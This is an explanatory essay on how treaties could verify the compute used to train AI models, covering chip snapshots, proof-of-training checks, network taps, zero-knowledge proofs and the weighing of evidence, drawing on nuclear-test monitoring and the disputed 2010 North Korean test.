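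The formula still needs calibration. If $a$ is wrong by 0.3, the yield is wrong by a factor of 2.5. In the 1980s, the United States said the Soviet Union had probably broken a treaty that limited underground tests to 150 kilotons. Many seismologists replied that formulas based on American tests in Nevada overstated Soviet yields, because the rock deep beneath Nevada absorbs more of the waves. In 1988 each country measured an explosion at the other's test site to help settle the dispute. Estimating compute from an AI model's capability requires similar calibration, but the right conversion changes every year.

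Xenon is a poor guide to yield because the amount that reaches a detector depends on both how much the bomb made and how much escaped. A 10-kiloton explosion that leaks 5% of its xenon releases as much as a 1-kiloton explosion that leaks 50%. The isotope ratios don't help because they are the same for large and small releases. The starting values in a model's weights have the same limitation, since they point to a type of chip but not to how many chips the developer used.

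## Records made during training so that the run can be proved later

An outsider can't work out from a finished model how many tokens it was trained on, and the developer may lie about the number. A government could instead require developers to keep records during the run that inspectors can check later and the developer can't secretly change. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) describes a plan for doing this, which later proposals build on. Chips would occasionally store a fingerprint of the weights in their memory, and developers would keep a transcript of the training. Inspectors would then pick chips at random and check that the training described in the transcript produces weights that match the stored fingerprints.

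### Hashes and commitments

The fingerprint is a cryptographic hash, a short string that a fixed procedure calculates from a file. SHA-256, a common procedure, always produces 32 bytes, whether the file is an email or a 14-terabyte checkpoint. Anyone who hashes the same file gets the same result, but changing a single bit gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same SHA-256 hash, or to work back from a hash to an unknown file.

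A developer can commit to a file by giving inspectors its hash, which reveals practically nothing about the contents. If the developer later shows them a file, they can hash it to check whether it is the same one. The commitment proves that the file existed when the inspectors received the hash, but a developer can commit to a false log as easily as to a true one. Inspectors therefore also need something that connects the record to what the chips did.

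Developers can commit to many files at once with a Merkle tree. They hash each file, hash the results in pairs, and repeat until one hash is left, called the root. Changing any file would change the root. To prove later that one of 1,000 checkpoints was in the tree, the developer needs to show only about ten other hashes.

### Fingerprints on the chips

During training, each chip holds only part of a large model's weights. Under Shavit's plan, the chip's firmware (its built-in control software) would pause the chip at random moments, on average once every ten days, and copy its weights. The firmware would store a hash of the copy where only the firmware can write, and send the copy to the developer's storage. The timing has to be random because a developer who knew the moment in advance could swap in other weights.

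An inspector who found a hash on a chip would ask the developer for the matching snapshot of the weights and the training transcript. The snapshot must have the right hash, and the training described in the transcript must lead to those weights. The inspector would then know which data and settings the run had used and how much computing it had done when the snapshot was taken. A false transcript is hard to fit to a real snapshot because a chip's share of the weights contains millions of numbers, which would have far more than $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ possible combinations even if each could take only two values. A developer with no transcript for a snapshot would fail the inspection.

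The chip's owner could try to disable the firmware, and Shavit assumes that a determined state with unlimited access to the hardware could succeed. But most such attacks damage the chip in ways that are hard to hide, so inspectors should examine the chips in person and check their serial numbers rather than rely on remote reports from them. If the owner doesn't want inspectors in the building, it can send the selected chips to a neutral site.

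### How many chips to inspect

If a run used a share $s$ of all the chips and inspectors pick $n$ at random, the chance that they miss every chip from the run is

$$(1-s)^n$$

If a run used 1% of the chips, inspecting 300 chips leaves a chance of $0.99^{300}$, or about 5%, of missing it. For a given share, the size of the cluster doesn't matter, so 300 inspections are enough for a run on 250 of 25,000 chips or 2,500 of 250,000. But if inspectors have to search a country with 10 million chips, a 2,500-chip run uses only 0.025% of them, and inspectors would have to check about 12,000 chips for the same 5% risk of missing it.

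This assumes that every chip in the run stored a snapshot. If a chip stores $f$ snapshots a day on average and the run lasts $t$ days, the chance that it stored at least one is

$$q = 1-e^{-ft}$$

and the chance of missing the run becomes $(1-sq)^n$. At one snapshot every ten days, $q$ is 95% for a 30-day run and 63% for a 10-day run. With 300 inspections and a run on 1% of the chips, the risk of missing it rises to about 6% for the longer run and 15% for the shorter one.

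A snapshot is also incriminating only if it was taken after the run passed the treaty's threshold, because the developer could legally have stopped before then. Shavit therefore calculates the chance of catching runs at least twice as large as the threshold. An inspectorate that wanted to catch smaller violations would have to set its own threshold lower.

Shavit estimated how many inspectors it would take to catch a training run of about 10^25 FLOP anywhere in the world, with 90% probability, within 30 days of its end. With 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, this would take 232,000 inspections a year. If each inspector did 1,000 a year, 232 inspectors would be enough, fewer than the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 20.2 million leading AI chips, which would roughly double the number of inspectors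 needed, but that still seems affordable for a treaty between large states.

The calculation fails if inspectors don't know about some of the chips, because they can't pick a chip that isn't on their list. Hundreds of thousands of AI chips were already in use in 2023, many without the security features the plan needs. Shavit proposes a register that follows each new chip from the factory to its owner. This is feasible because fewer than two dozen factories could make such chips in 2023, but the register would do little to find chips already smuggled.

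Inspectors also couldn't require snapshots from every chip on the list. Some chips do scientific work, and Shavit knew of no reliable way for the firmware to distinguish that work from training. Some chips would therefore need an exemption, which a developer could misuse.

The records must last until someone inspects them. If a treaty let developers delete snapshots and transcripts after 90 days, inspectors could no longer check a run that aroused suspicion six months later. Developers would also have to keep transcripts of their small runs, because inspectors can't tell from a fragment of the weights how large the run was.

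### Checking a transcript without repeating the run

Inspectors could check a transcript by repeating the whole run, but a regulator that did this for every model would need as much computing as all developers combined. In 2021, Hengrui Jia and colleagues proposed a check that takes less computing, called proof of learning, meant for developers who need to prove that they trained a model themselves. The developer saves checkpoints regularly. The checker loads one of them, trains it on the data that the transcript lists next, and compares the result with the following checkpoint.

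A run of 700,000 updates with a checkpoint every 1,000 has 700 such segments, so re-running seven of them takes 1% of the run's compute. If 10% of the segments were false, inspectors who re-ran seven at random would miss all the false ones 48% of the time. To bring this below 5%, they would have to re-run 29 segments, using about 4% of the run's compute.

Early schemes of this kind accepted some forged transcripts. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud proposed several fixes in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023). They call the result "proof of training data" because it aims to show which data produced the model as well as that its owner did the work.

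One solution is to stop the developer from choosing the random seed. The developer hashes every document in the data set, then hashes the results together with a random number of its own. The final hash determines the starting weights and the order of the data, so changing one letter in one document would change all the starting weights and reshuffle the data. The developer therefore can't tailor documents to steer the weights towards a chosen result, because it has to fix all the documents before it can know what the weights will be when training reaches each one.

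Another fix relies on the tendency of a model to predict text unusually well just after training on it. For each segment, inspectors take 1% of the documents listed in the transcript and compare how well the model predicts them with how well it predicts similar text that the developer held back from training. The model's advantage on the listed documents should jump at the checkpoint that follows the segment. If it doesn't, inspectors re-run the segment. This works better than membership inference on a finished model because inspectors have checkpoints from just before and just after each segment.

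These tests take about 1.3% of the compute used for the original training, not counting the re-runs. For a run like Olmo 3's, that would be about 14,000 GPU-hours, or $27,000 at $2 an hour. Choi and colleagues tried the tests mainly on GPT-2 with 124 million weights, and could distinguish an honest segment from one that had skipped 5% of its data. They also looked for the memorisation pattern in models with up to a billion weights, and found it was clearer in larger models. It was weaker near the end of training, when the learning rate is low.

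Hidden extra data are harder to detect than missing data, because inspectors can't test the model on documents they don't have. They can still measure how far the weights moved between checkpoints. When Choi and colleagues added 50% more data of the same kind to one segment, or 5% more of a different kind, the weights moved noticeably further than in other segments. A modest addition to a few segments would escape detection. That may matter little for a treaty that limits total computing, but a great deal for one that bans training on certain material, such as weapons research.

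The method also can't handle reinforcement learning, because the developer can't hash the model's attempts before the model makes them. This gap is bigger now than in 2023, since developers do much more reinforcement learning.

### When two chips give different answers

If inspectors re-run a segment on a different type of chip, rounding differences will keep the new weights from exactly matching the developer's. Rounding can make a sum depend on the order in which the numbers are added. In a common 16-bit format, adding 65,504 and −65,504 and then adding 1 gives 1. But adding 1 to −65,504 first gives −65,504 again, because the format has no values between −65,504 and −65,472, and adding 65,504 then gives 0.

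Chips with different designs split long sums differently, so they add the numbers in different orders and may round at different points. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which two large numbers cancel and the correct answer is 0.002. Nvidia's A100 returns 0.0020 and its L40S returns 0. Such differences grow during a run because each update starts from the weights the previous one produced.

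Inspectors can allow for this by accepting weights that are close enough, but a dishonest developer can exploit the same allowance. Inspectors also can't compare hashes of the weights, because a difference in the last digit of one weight changes the whole hash.

*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) describes a way to make the developer's and auditor's results match exactly. The developer calculates with 64-bit numbers and rounds to 32 bits after each layer. This removes nearly all the differences, since they first appear in the last digits. Occasionally a number lies so close to a rounding boundary that one chip rounds it up and another rounds it down, so the developer logs which way it rounded and the auditor uses the log to round the same way.

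With this method, three types of Nvidia GPU produced identical weights, both when fully training an image-recognition model with 23 million weights and when fine-tuning GPT-2 with 117 million. The auditor can then compare the root hashes of the two Merkle trees. If they match, the developer trained as it claimed. If they differ, the two sides work down the trees to the first checkpoint where they disagree, which takes about ten comparisons for 700 checkpoints. A judge then has to repeat only the training segment that ends at that checkpoint to see who is right.

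The exact match makes the developer's training take 1.2 to 1.4 times as long, and the logs are very large. Each GPT-2 update covered 512 tokens and added about 20 megabytes. At that rate, a log for Olmo 3's 5.5 trillion tokens would take up about 215 petabytes, even if the model were no bigger than GPT-2. Almost all of the log would go unused, because the auditor used less than one in ten million of the logged decisions. Srivastava and colleagues suggest predicting which decisions the auditor will need, but nobody could use the current method for a large run.

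More recently, Badash and colleagues tried to avoid the need for the logs. They tested how Nvidia's chips order and round their sums, then wrote a program that does the same on an ordinary processor. It reproduced every matrix multiplication they tried, bit for bit, for three families of GPU. The developer doesn't have to change anything, and the auditor needs to know only which GPU did the work. An ordinary processor is much slower than a GPU, so the method suits small samples. The three families don't include Blackwell, and a full training update also involves other calculations, though earlier software already reproduces some of those.

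A 2025 system called Verde instead controls the order of the additions so that different Nvidia GPUs give identical answers. Cankaya reviews Verde and other methods in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced AI. Cankaya argues that a developer can avoid most of the slowdown by recording the type of chip, the software versions, the batch sizes, and how it divided the work among chips. An auditor could then reproduce the rounding. So far, Cankaya has demonstrated this for a model answering queries, but not for training.

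### Network taps and a sealed room

Even a perfect re-run requires the developer to hand over its data, code and weights. A company might give these to its own government, but a state would be very unlikely to give them to a rival. Shavit proposes using a cluster that both sides trust and that is cut off from all networks. The developer would load the files there, and inspectors would learn only the result of the check.

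Such a cluster is hard to build because neither side will trust chips that the other has made or could have tampered with. Arms-control researchers have tried for three decades to make electronics that both sides of a nuclear treaty could trust, but Cankaya writes that they succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

Cankaya's design therefore doesn't require a shared chip. Devices called network taps copy the data that pass through the data centre's cables, hash them and send the hashes to the inspectors. The developer keeps the data and can recalculate the hashes to check that the taps sent nothing else. Later, the inspectors choose some hashes at random, and the developer must bring the matching data to a sealed room in the same building. There, at least three separate sets of computers repeat the calculation, including one trusted by the developer's side, one by the inspectors' side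 and one by a third party. No result leaves the room unless they all agree.

The sampling formula applies here too, with pieces of work in place of chips. If 1% of the work was illegal, 300 random checks would find some of it 95% of the time. If 0.1% was illegal, inspectors would need 3,000 checks for the same chance. If the data for a hash are missing, the developer has failed the check.

A wrong result is harder to interpret. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, by Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, cites a rate of roughly one undetected chip error per 10,000 to 100,000 GPU-hours. At that rate, an honest run of ten million GPU-hours would contain between 100 and 1,000 errors. Cankaya wants the two sides to agree in advance how they will investigate a mismatch, which seems essential if an accusation could end the treaty.

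The taps can go into existing data centres, and much of the equipment is already on sale. The Frankfurt stock exchange uses 60 devices to copy and time-stamp the traffic on its network. Cankaya hopes to install a complete system within weeks or months, for less than 10% of the cost of the hardware it monitors and ideally less than 1%.

Training is harder to tap than answering queries. A few hundred chips can answer queries as a closed group that exchanges mostly text with the outside, which a tap can easily handle. During training, chips across the whole cluster keep exchanging gradients, so inspectors would have to treat the cluster as one group or tap the very fast links inside it. Cankaya suggests copying only random samples from those links, but engineers still have to establish whether the cables can tolerate splitters at such speeds. Inspectors would also have to stop the developer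 from sending data around the taps, for example by radio or through the power lines.

Scher and Thiergart suggest making some chips unsuitable for large runs. Inspectors could let groups of, say, 128 chips communicate freely among themselves but limit their outside connections to speeds that are enough for sending text answers to queries but too slow for taking part efficiently in a large run. Inspectors would then need training records only from the remaining chips.

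### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof could make the sealed room unnecessary, because it lets a developer convince inspectors that a calculation on committed data gave a certain result without showing them the data. The difficulty is the amount of computing it takes. Cankaya cites a system that takes 803 seconds on one GPU to prove that a model with 13 billion weights correctly processed 2,048 tokens. At that rate, proving just the predictions for one batch of about 8 million tokens in Olmo 3's main stage would take about 36 GPU-days. Proving them for all 700,000 updates would take about 70,000 GPU-years, compared with 120 for the whole training run.

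In June 2026, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues proposed a design that would prove only random samples of the computation. Before training, the developer commits to the data, the starting values and a description of the model. During training, it commits to six tables of intermediate results per layer at every update, while network taps hash the traffic between machines. An auditor can pick an update and ask for proof that a sample of its numbers is correct. The design samples 4,605 numbers per table because, if 1% of a table's numbers were wrong, the chance of missing them all would be $0.99^{4605}$, or about $10^{-20}$.

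That tiny probability applies only to a table that the auditor checks. Numbers in the paper imply that a complete proof of one update of a model with 405 billion weights would take 1,024 GPUs about seven hours. About 14 such proofs would use computing time equal to 1% of a run of ten million GPU-hours. Most checks would therefore have to cover only part of an update, and the auditor would have to check enough updates to make cheating risky.

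The design could also prove that a run stayed below a limit such as 10^25 FLOP. The developer would commit to the limit beforehand, and the proofs would include a running total of operations and show that it was still within the limit. This would establish the size of a run much better than any estimate from the finished model, without revealing the model's design. The proofs would not cover a second run on chips the auditor didn't know about.

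Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that the system would add 2 to 10% to the cost of training. Most of this comes from making the chips produce exactly repeatable results, which added 1.6 to 8.2% in tests of a 7-billion-weight model on eight GPUs. The extra cost could be much higher for large models that use long passages or divide each layer among several chips. The paper lists faster repeatable calculation as one of 13 open problems.

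The riskiest of the 13 is the proof of the slope calculation. By June 2026, nobody had demonstrated one for a language model with even a million weights in the number formats that GPUs use. If such a proof turns out to be impossible, the design would have to change. The design also doesn't yet cover mixtures of experts, reinforcement learning or runs spread over several data centres, so it could not have verified Kimi K3. The paper's title calls verification "possible", but "plausible" would fit the evidence better. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect a working prototype in about 36 months, or mid-2029, if researchers in several fields make progress together.

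### What exists so far

The table gives the state of each part in mid-2026.

| Part | State |
|---|---|
| Weight snapshots by chip firmware | Designed |
| Tests of training transcripts | Tried on small language models |
| Exact repetition on another type of GPU | Done for models with up to 117 million weights |
| GPU multiplication reproduced on an ordinary processor | Public code for three GPU families |
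| Network taps | Ordinary taps on sale; a version secure against both sides not yet built |
| Sealed room with three sets of computers | Designed |
| Zero-knowledge proof of a large run | Designed, with 13 open problems |

The parts that work are mostly software, and researchers tested them on models thousands of times smaller than Kimi K3. Nobody has finished the parts that would connect a record to particular chips, such as the firmware and the secure taps. Scher and Thiergart think that more access can often make up for missing technology. If the host lets inspectors live at a data centre, count its chips and watch its doors, they don't need such sophisticated firmware.

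### Runs that have already ended

These systems have to be in place before the run starts, because none of them can make up for records that nobody kept. Chips can't hash weights that a later job has overwritten, and a tap can't copy traffic that has already passed.

A developer that happened to keep its data, settings and checkpoints can give them to inspectors after training. Anyone with enough GPUs could use Olmo 3's public files to re-run parts of its training and compare the results. Matching results would be good evidence that the published run produced the published weights, but weaker evidence than a record made under inspection, because a dishonest developer would have had months to prepare a false transcript and could have chosen the seed to suit it. They also wouldn't show what else the developer's chips had been doing during the run.

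If a treaty required these records from 2029, inspectors could therefore use them to verify runs from that year onwards. For Kimi K3 and every other model trained before then, they would have to rely on whatever the developer kept and whatever traces survived.

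## What a trace proves, and whether it comes in time

If nobody monitored a training run, investigators have to rely on whatever traces survive, and few of these prove on their own that a run took place. Two months of steady power use, for example, could come from training a model or from answering queries. To judge how strongly a trace supports the conclusion that a run took place, an investigator has to compare how probable the trace would be with a run and without one.

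### Weighing a trace

The likelihood ratio of a trace is its probability if the event happened, divided by its probability if the event did not happen:

$$L = \frac{P(\text{trace} \mid \text{event})}{P(\text{trace} \mid \text{no event})}$$

The investigator estimates the odds that the event happened from everything else known, then multiplies them by $L$. If the trace is equally probable whether or not the event happened, $L$ is 1 and the odds stay the same.

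Suppose a government thinks there is a 5% chance, or odds of 1 to 19, that a certain data centre carried out a secret training run. It then looks for two traces. The probabilities in the table are illustrative.

| Trace | Probability with a run | Probability without a run | Ratio if found | Ratio if missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady power use for two months | 90% | 30% | 3 | 0.14 |
| Report from an employee | 20% | 1% | 20 | 0.81 |

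If the government finds both, the odds become

$$\frac{1}{19} \times 3 \times 20 = \frac{60}{19}$$

or about 3 to 1, a probability of 76%. With the power records alone, the probability would be only 14%. The employee's report counts for more because it would be hard to explain if there was no run.

Multiplying the ratios is valid only if the traces are independent, meaning that once we know whether the run happened, finding one trace doesn't make the other more likely. Power records and a thermal image of the same data centre are not independent, because a busy site uses power and gives off heat whatever it is computing. An investigator who already had the power records would learn almost nothing from the image.

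The last column shows why a missing trace is often only weak evidence against a run. If no employee comes forward, the ratio is 0.81, because 80% of real runs would produce no report either. A government that had already found steady power use would then lower its estimate of the chance of a run only from 14% to 11%.

The missing xenon after North Korea's 2009 test is a similar case. Two of the country's six announced tests left no xenon that anyone could link to them, so the chance of finding none was perhaps a third even if the explosion was nuclear. At those odds, an analyst who was 95% sure beforehand that the explosion was nuclear should still have been 86% sure afterwards. De Geer thinks the missing xenon should not have surprised anyone, because North Korea had learned from its first test and carried out the second at a depth of about 550 metres instead of 200. Measurements at the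 site would have been far more informative. De Geer cites an estimate that xenon-133 at the surface there could have reached several thousand becquerels per cubic metre two weeks after the explosion.

A legal duty to keep records would make missing records stronger evidence of cheating. At present, an honest developer may well have deleted its logs or lost some when a GPU failed. If a treaty required developers to keep their logs, honest ones nearly always would. If 2% of honest developers and 80% of cheats then failed to produce their logs, missing logs would be 40 times as likely with a cheat as with an honest developer.

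### The alleged test of May 2010

In 2012 De Geer, a Swedish radiochemist, inferred a North Korean test from radioactive traces alone, without a seismic signal.

On 13 May 2010, a South Korean station at Geojin, near the border with the North, collected air with four times as much xenon-135 activity as xenon-133. That ratio had stayed below 0.55 at the station since 2007. Because xenon-135 has a half-life of nine hours, the fission that produced it must have been recent. Starting two days later, a station on Okinawa detected barium-140 and lanthanum-140 for a week, neither of which it had ever found before. A station at Ussuriysk detected lanthanum-140 on three days, and one at Takasaki measured raised xenon levels.

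Barium-140 is a solid, but it forms from xenon-140, a gas with a half-life of 13.6 seconds. None of the stations found the iodine or tellurium that a reactor accident would normally also release. De Geer concluded that an explosion had driven gas out of the ground almost at once, while some barrier held back everything else. The ratio of lanthanum to barium dated the explosion to 10 or 11 May.

But Geojin had found no xenon-133m, which De Geer could explain only if some of the xenon-133 came from an earlier source. De Geer therefore proposed that North Korea had carried out another test in the same chamber in mid-April. A North Korean newspaper seemed to support this, since it had reported on 12 May that the country's scientists had achieved nuclear fusion on 15 April.

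Wright (2013), in *Low-Yield Nuclear Testing by North Korea in May 2010*, tested the claim by using weather data to model the movement of air. In the model, air that left the test site on 11 May passed almost directly over Okinawa at the time of the first barium detection. The paths of air traced backwards from Okinawa and Geojin crossed only near the test site. But such models commonly misplace a path by 20 to 30% of its length, and Wright could not exclude a Russian naval base at Bolshoi Kamen as the source. Wright also set aside the Takasaki detections, because such xenon levels were not unusual there and the air did not seem to have come from North Korea.

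Jeffrey Lewis, an arms-control specialist, thought a test was possible but did not accept that it was more likely than not. In 38 North's *The Great 2010 DPRK Nuclear Test Debate* (2015), he objected that the proposed explanation kept changing to fit the data. De Geer's second paper had dropped the April test, and another group had dated the explosion much later, with a date range that overlapped his by only a few hours. Nobody had looked thoroughly at other sources, such as Japan's Monju reactor, which had started up on 9 May and set off several radiation alarms over two days. The authorities later said the alarms were false.

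Lewis also worried about people searching for support after the fact. If each of 20 unrelated data sets has a 10% chance of containing an accidental match, the chance of finding at least one is 88%. An American scientific panel had faced this problem after a satellite recorded a flash over the South Atlantic in 1979 that looked like a nuclear explosion. The panel suspected that a search for evidence of an imaginary explosion at a random time would have found support of similar quality.

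Seismologists looked for the explosion. Schaff, Kim and Richards (2012) searched the five days that De Geer had suggested and found nothing. In 2015 Miao Zhang and Lianxing Wen reported a tiny event early on 12 May, about nine minutes after the earlier search period ended. They placed it within a kilometre of the 2009 test and called it a nuclear explosion of about 3 tons. This gave De Geer's supporters a seismic signal, but it undermined one of the original arguments, because the newspaper had gone to press before the event and its report of nuclear fusion was apparently a coincidence.

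In *Evaluation of a Seismic Event, 12 May 2010, in North Korea* (2017), Kim, Richards and colleagues agreed that the event was real but thought it looked like an earthquake. They found matching signals at five stations and multiplied the chances of a false alarm at each, which gave a combined chance of about one in 77 billion. Their identification of the event was much less certain. They compared its compression and shear waves with those of 12 earthquakes and 12 explosions. Their rule for telling the two apart assumed that both were equally likely beforehand, and they had developed it at a different station from those that recorded the event. When they built a similar rule from another network's data and tested it at the station where they had developed the first, it misclassified about half the earthquakes as explosions. They said they had no rigorous proof that the event was an earthquake.

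*Reexamination confirming additional seismic evidence for the 12 May 2010 low-yield nuclear test* (2025) used recordings from the same Chinese network as Kim and colleagues but reached the opposite conclusion. It places the event within 2 km of the 2009 test, instead of 4 to 10 km away, and classifies it as a small explosion. It also finds that the signs of an explosion vary from station to station, which casts some doubt on applying a rule developed at one station to others.

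Later that year, Schaff, Richards and Kim (2025), in *seismicity for parts of the northern Korean peninsula*, reported several hundred small seismic events a year in and near the north of the country, including natural tremors and blasting. If 300 a year occurred at random times, any two-day period would have an 81% chance of containing at least one. The match in time is therefore very weak evidence. The seismic case depends on the event's exact location and on whether it was an explosion, and the two groups disagree about both.

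38 North's *The Great 2010 DPRK Nuclear Test Debate Continues* (2015) reviewed satellite images of the test site from 2009 to 2011 and called them suspicious but inconclusive. Lewis's verdict of "not proven" still seems right, although the 2025 analysis has since strengthened the case. Lewis, like Kim and colleagues, sees an on-site inspection as the way to resolve such a dispute, but the treaty that would allow one is not in force.

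### One kind of trace in the weights

The Blackwell fingerprint also depends on one kind of trace. An accidental match is not a serious worry, so the uncertain step is inferring that the chips that generated the starting values also did the training.

Suppose, again for illustration, that a developer training on Blackwell has a 95% chance of generating its starting values there too, and a developer training on other chips has a 5% chance. A match to Blackwell then gives a likelihood ratio of 19 in favor of training on Blackwell. A match 1,000 standard deviations from chance, instead of 49, would not raise that ratio, because a closer match doesn't make it any less likely that the developer switched chips.

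This matters for DeepSeek V4 because DeepSeek said it had used Huawei's Ascend chips to train the model (Fortune, 2026). The fingerprint does not rule this out, since a run can use both kinds of chip.

A different kind of evidence, such as rental records or an engineer's testimony, would now help more than a closer fingerprint match. The American official who accused DeepSeek in February 2026 cannot have relied on V4's published weights, because DeepSeek had not released them yet. The accusation and the fingerprint are therefore probably separate evidence, though outsiders can't judge how good the official's source was.

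The Korean dispute also suggests that anyone who now searches customs data or satellite images for signs of these chips will probably find some coincidences. They should therefore decide beforehand what would count as a match and report how many places they searched.

### Faults and cheating

Records made on purpose during a run can also be ambiguous. If inspectors repeat a piece of the developer's work and get a different result, that does not show that the developer cheated. Cankaya mentions that a cosmic ray could have flipped a bit in a chip, or the inspectors' own software could contain a mistake.

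The number of mismatches can be more informative than any one of them. At the rate of chip errors that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite, inspectors who repeated 100,000 GPU-hours of an honest developer's work should expect between one and ten mismatches. Five would be unremarkable, but 50 would need an explanation. A developer that knew this could still try to limit its cheating so that the total number of mismatches stayed within the expected range.

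Cankaya warns that a state has less reason to fear inspections if it can pass off cheating as a malfunction, but that the agreement will soon collapse if inspectors treat every malfunction as cheating. Cankaya proposes testing the system until both sides know what its ordinary faults look like, and agreeing on how many to tolerate. If more faults than that occur, the developer would have to reveal more and more until the cause is clear.

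### From 12 days to seven months

The monitoring network first detected xenon 12 days after North Korea's 2006 test and 55 days after its 2013 test. DePue published the fingerprint on 12 November 2026, 202 days after DeepSeek released V4 on 24 April. The starting values date from the beginning of the run, so the full delay was longer, roughly nine months if training took two or three months, as DePue assumes for most of these models.

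The nuclear delays depended on how long the gas took to escape and reach a station. The evidence about V4 was available on the day of its release, but nobody had published a method for reading it. Now that a method exists, investigators can work much faster. DePue's report, for example, already covered Kimi K3.1-Pro, which came out in November. If a developer keeps a model private, however, investigators may have to wait years for a leak or a witness.

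### What late proof can still do

A nuclear test is over in a moment, and the tester keeps what it learned even if the test is proven later. A trained model remains useful, so a government that proves a violation months later may still be able to stop the developer from using it. That prospect could also deter developers, if the penalty is large enough and proof arrives soon enough.

In an illustrative case, a forbidden model earns its developer $10 million a month for a year, after which it is obsolete. There is a 50% chance that a government proves the violation after $t$ months, shuts the model down and imposes a fine of $200 million. The developer's expected profit, in millions of dollars, is

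$$\tfrac{1}{2}(10t - 200) + \tfrac{1}{2}(120) = 5t - 40$$

Cheating is profitable on average unless proof comes within eight months. If proof takes two months, the expected loss is $30 million. The calculation assumes that someone can collect the fine, which may not be true if a state runs the project. A state may also value a model for reasons other than money.

Traces that last for years strengthen deterrence. A developer that publishes its weights today can't know what methods researchers will invent, so it has to consider what they might be able to learn from the weights in 2030.

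Late proof can also support restrictions on a developer's next run. On 16 November 2026, the US Commerce Department announced rules that bar data centres outside the United States from supplying Chinese customers with significant computing power without a licence. The rules took effect three days later (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026, *Jensen Huang is back, but China’s AI chip crunch is far from over*). The announcement came four days after DePue's report, but that does not show that the report caused it. Officials had been making similar accusations for months, and governments seldom write such rules in four days.

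The rules show how much such restrictions can affect developers. One analyst estimates that overseas data centres supply about 30% of the AI computing available to Chinese firms. Tencent said its next generation of models could take longer to develop. Bankers paused work on a $480 million loan for Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data centre that would serve ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. Another analyst told Kok and colleagues that start-ups such as Moonshot and MiniMax were the most vulnerable, because they would have to rent computing from their rivals.

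The rules may also make future fingerprints more incriminating. Before November, a Chinese company could apparently rent Blackwell chips in Malaysia without breaking American rules, so a match was weak evidence of a violation. If a large Chinese model begins training after 19 November and matches Blackwell, the match will have fewer innocent explanations. But an investigator would need other evidence of when the run began, because the starting values don't show the date.

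Proof after seven months may come too late for a dangerous model, since people could already have used the model to do harm. At the rate of algorithmic progress that *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates, another developer could by then match the model with about a third of the computing power used to train it, so stopping the original would achieve less than on the day of release.

Whether a government can stop a model depends on who has the weights. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). Anthropic could withdraw them because it had not released the weights. Moonshot could close its own Kimi K3 service, but anyone who had downloaded the weights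 could keep using, changing and sharing them.

Publishing the weights therefore makes a violation easier to prove but much harder to remedy. If the developer keeps the weights private, a government with authority over the developer could order it to withdraw the model, but the government would first need records, witnesses or an inspection to prove the violation.
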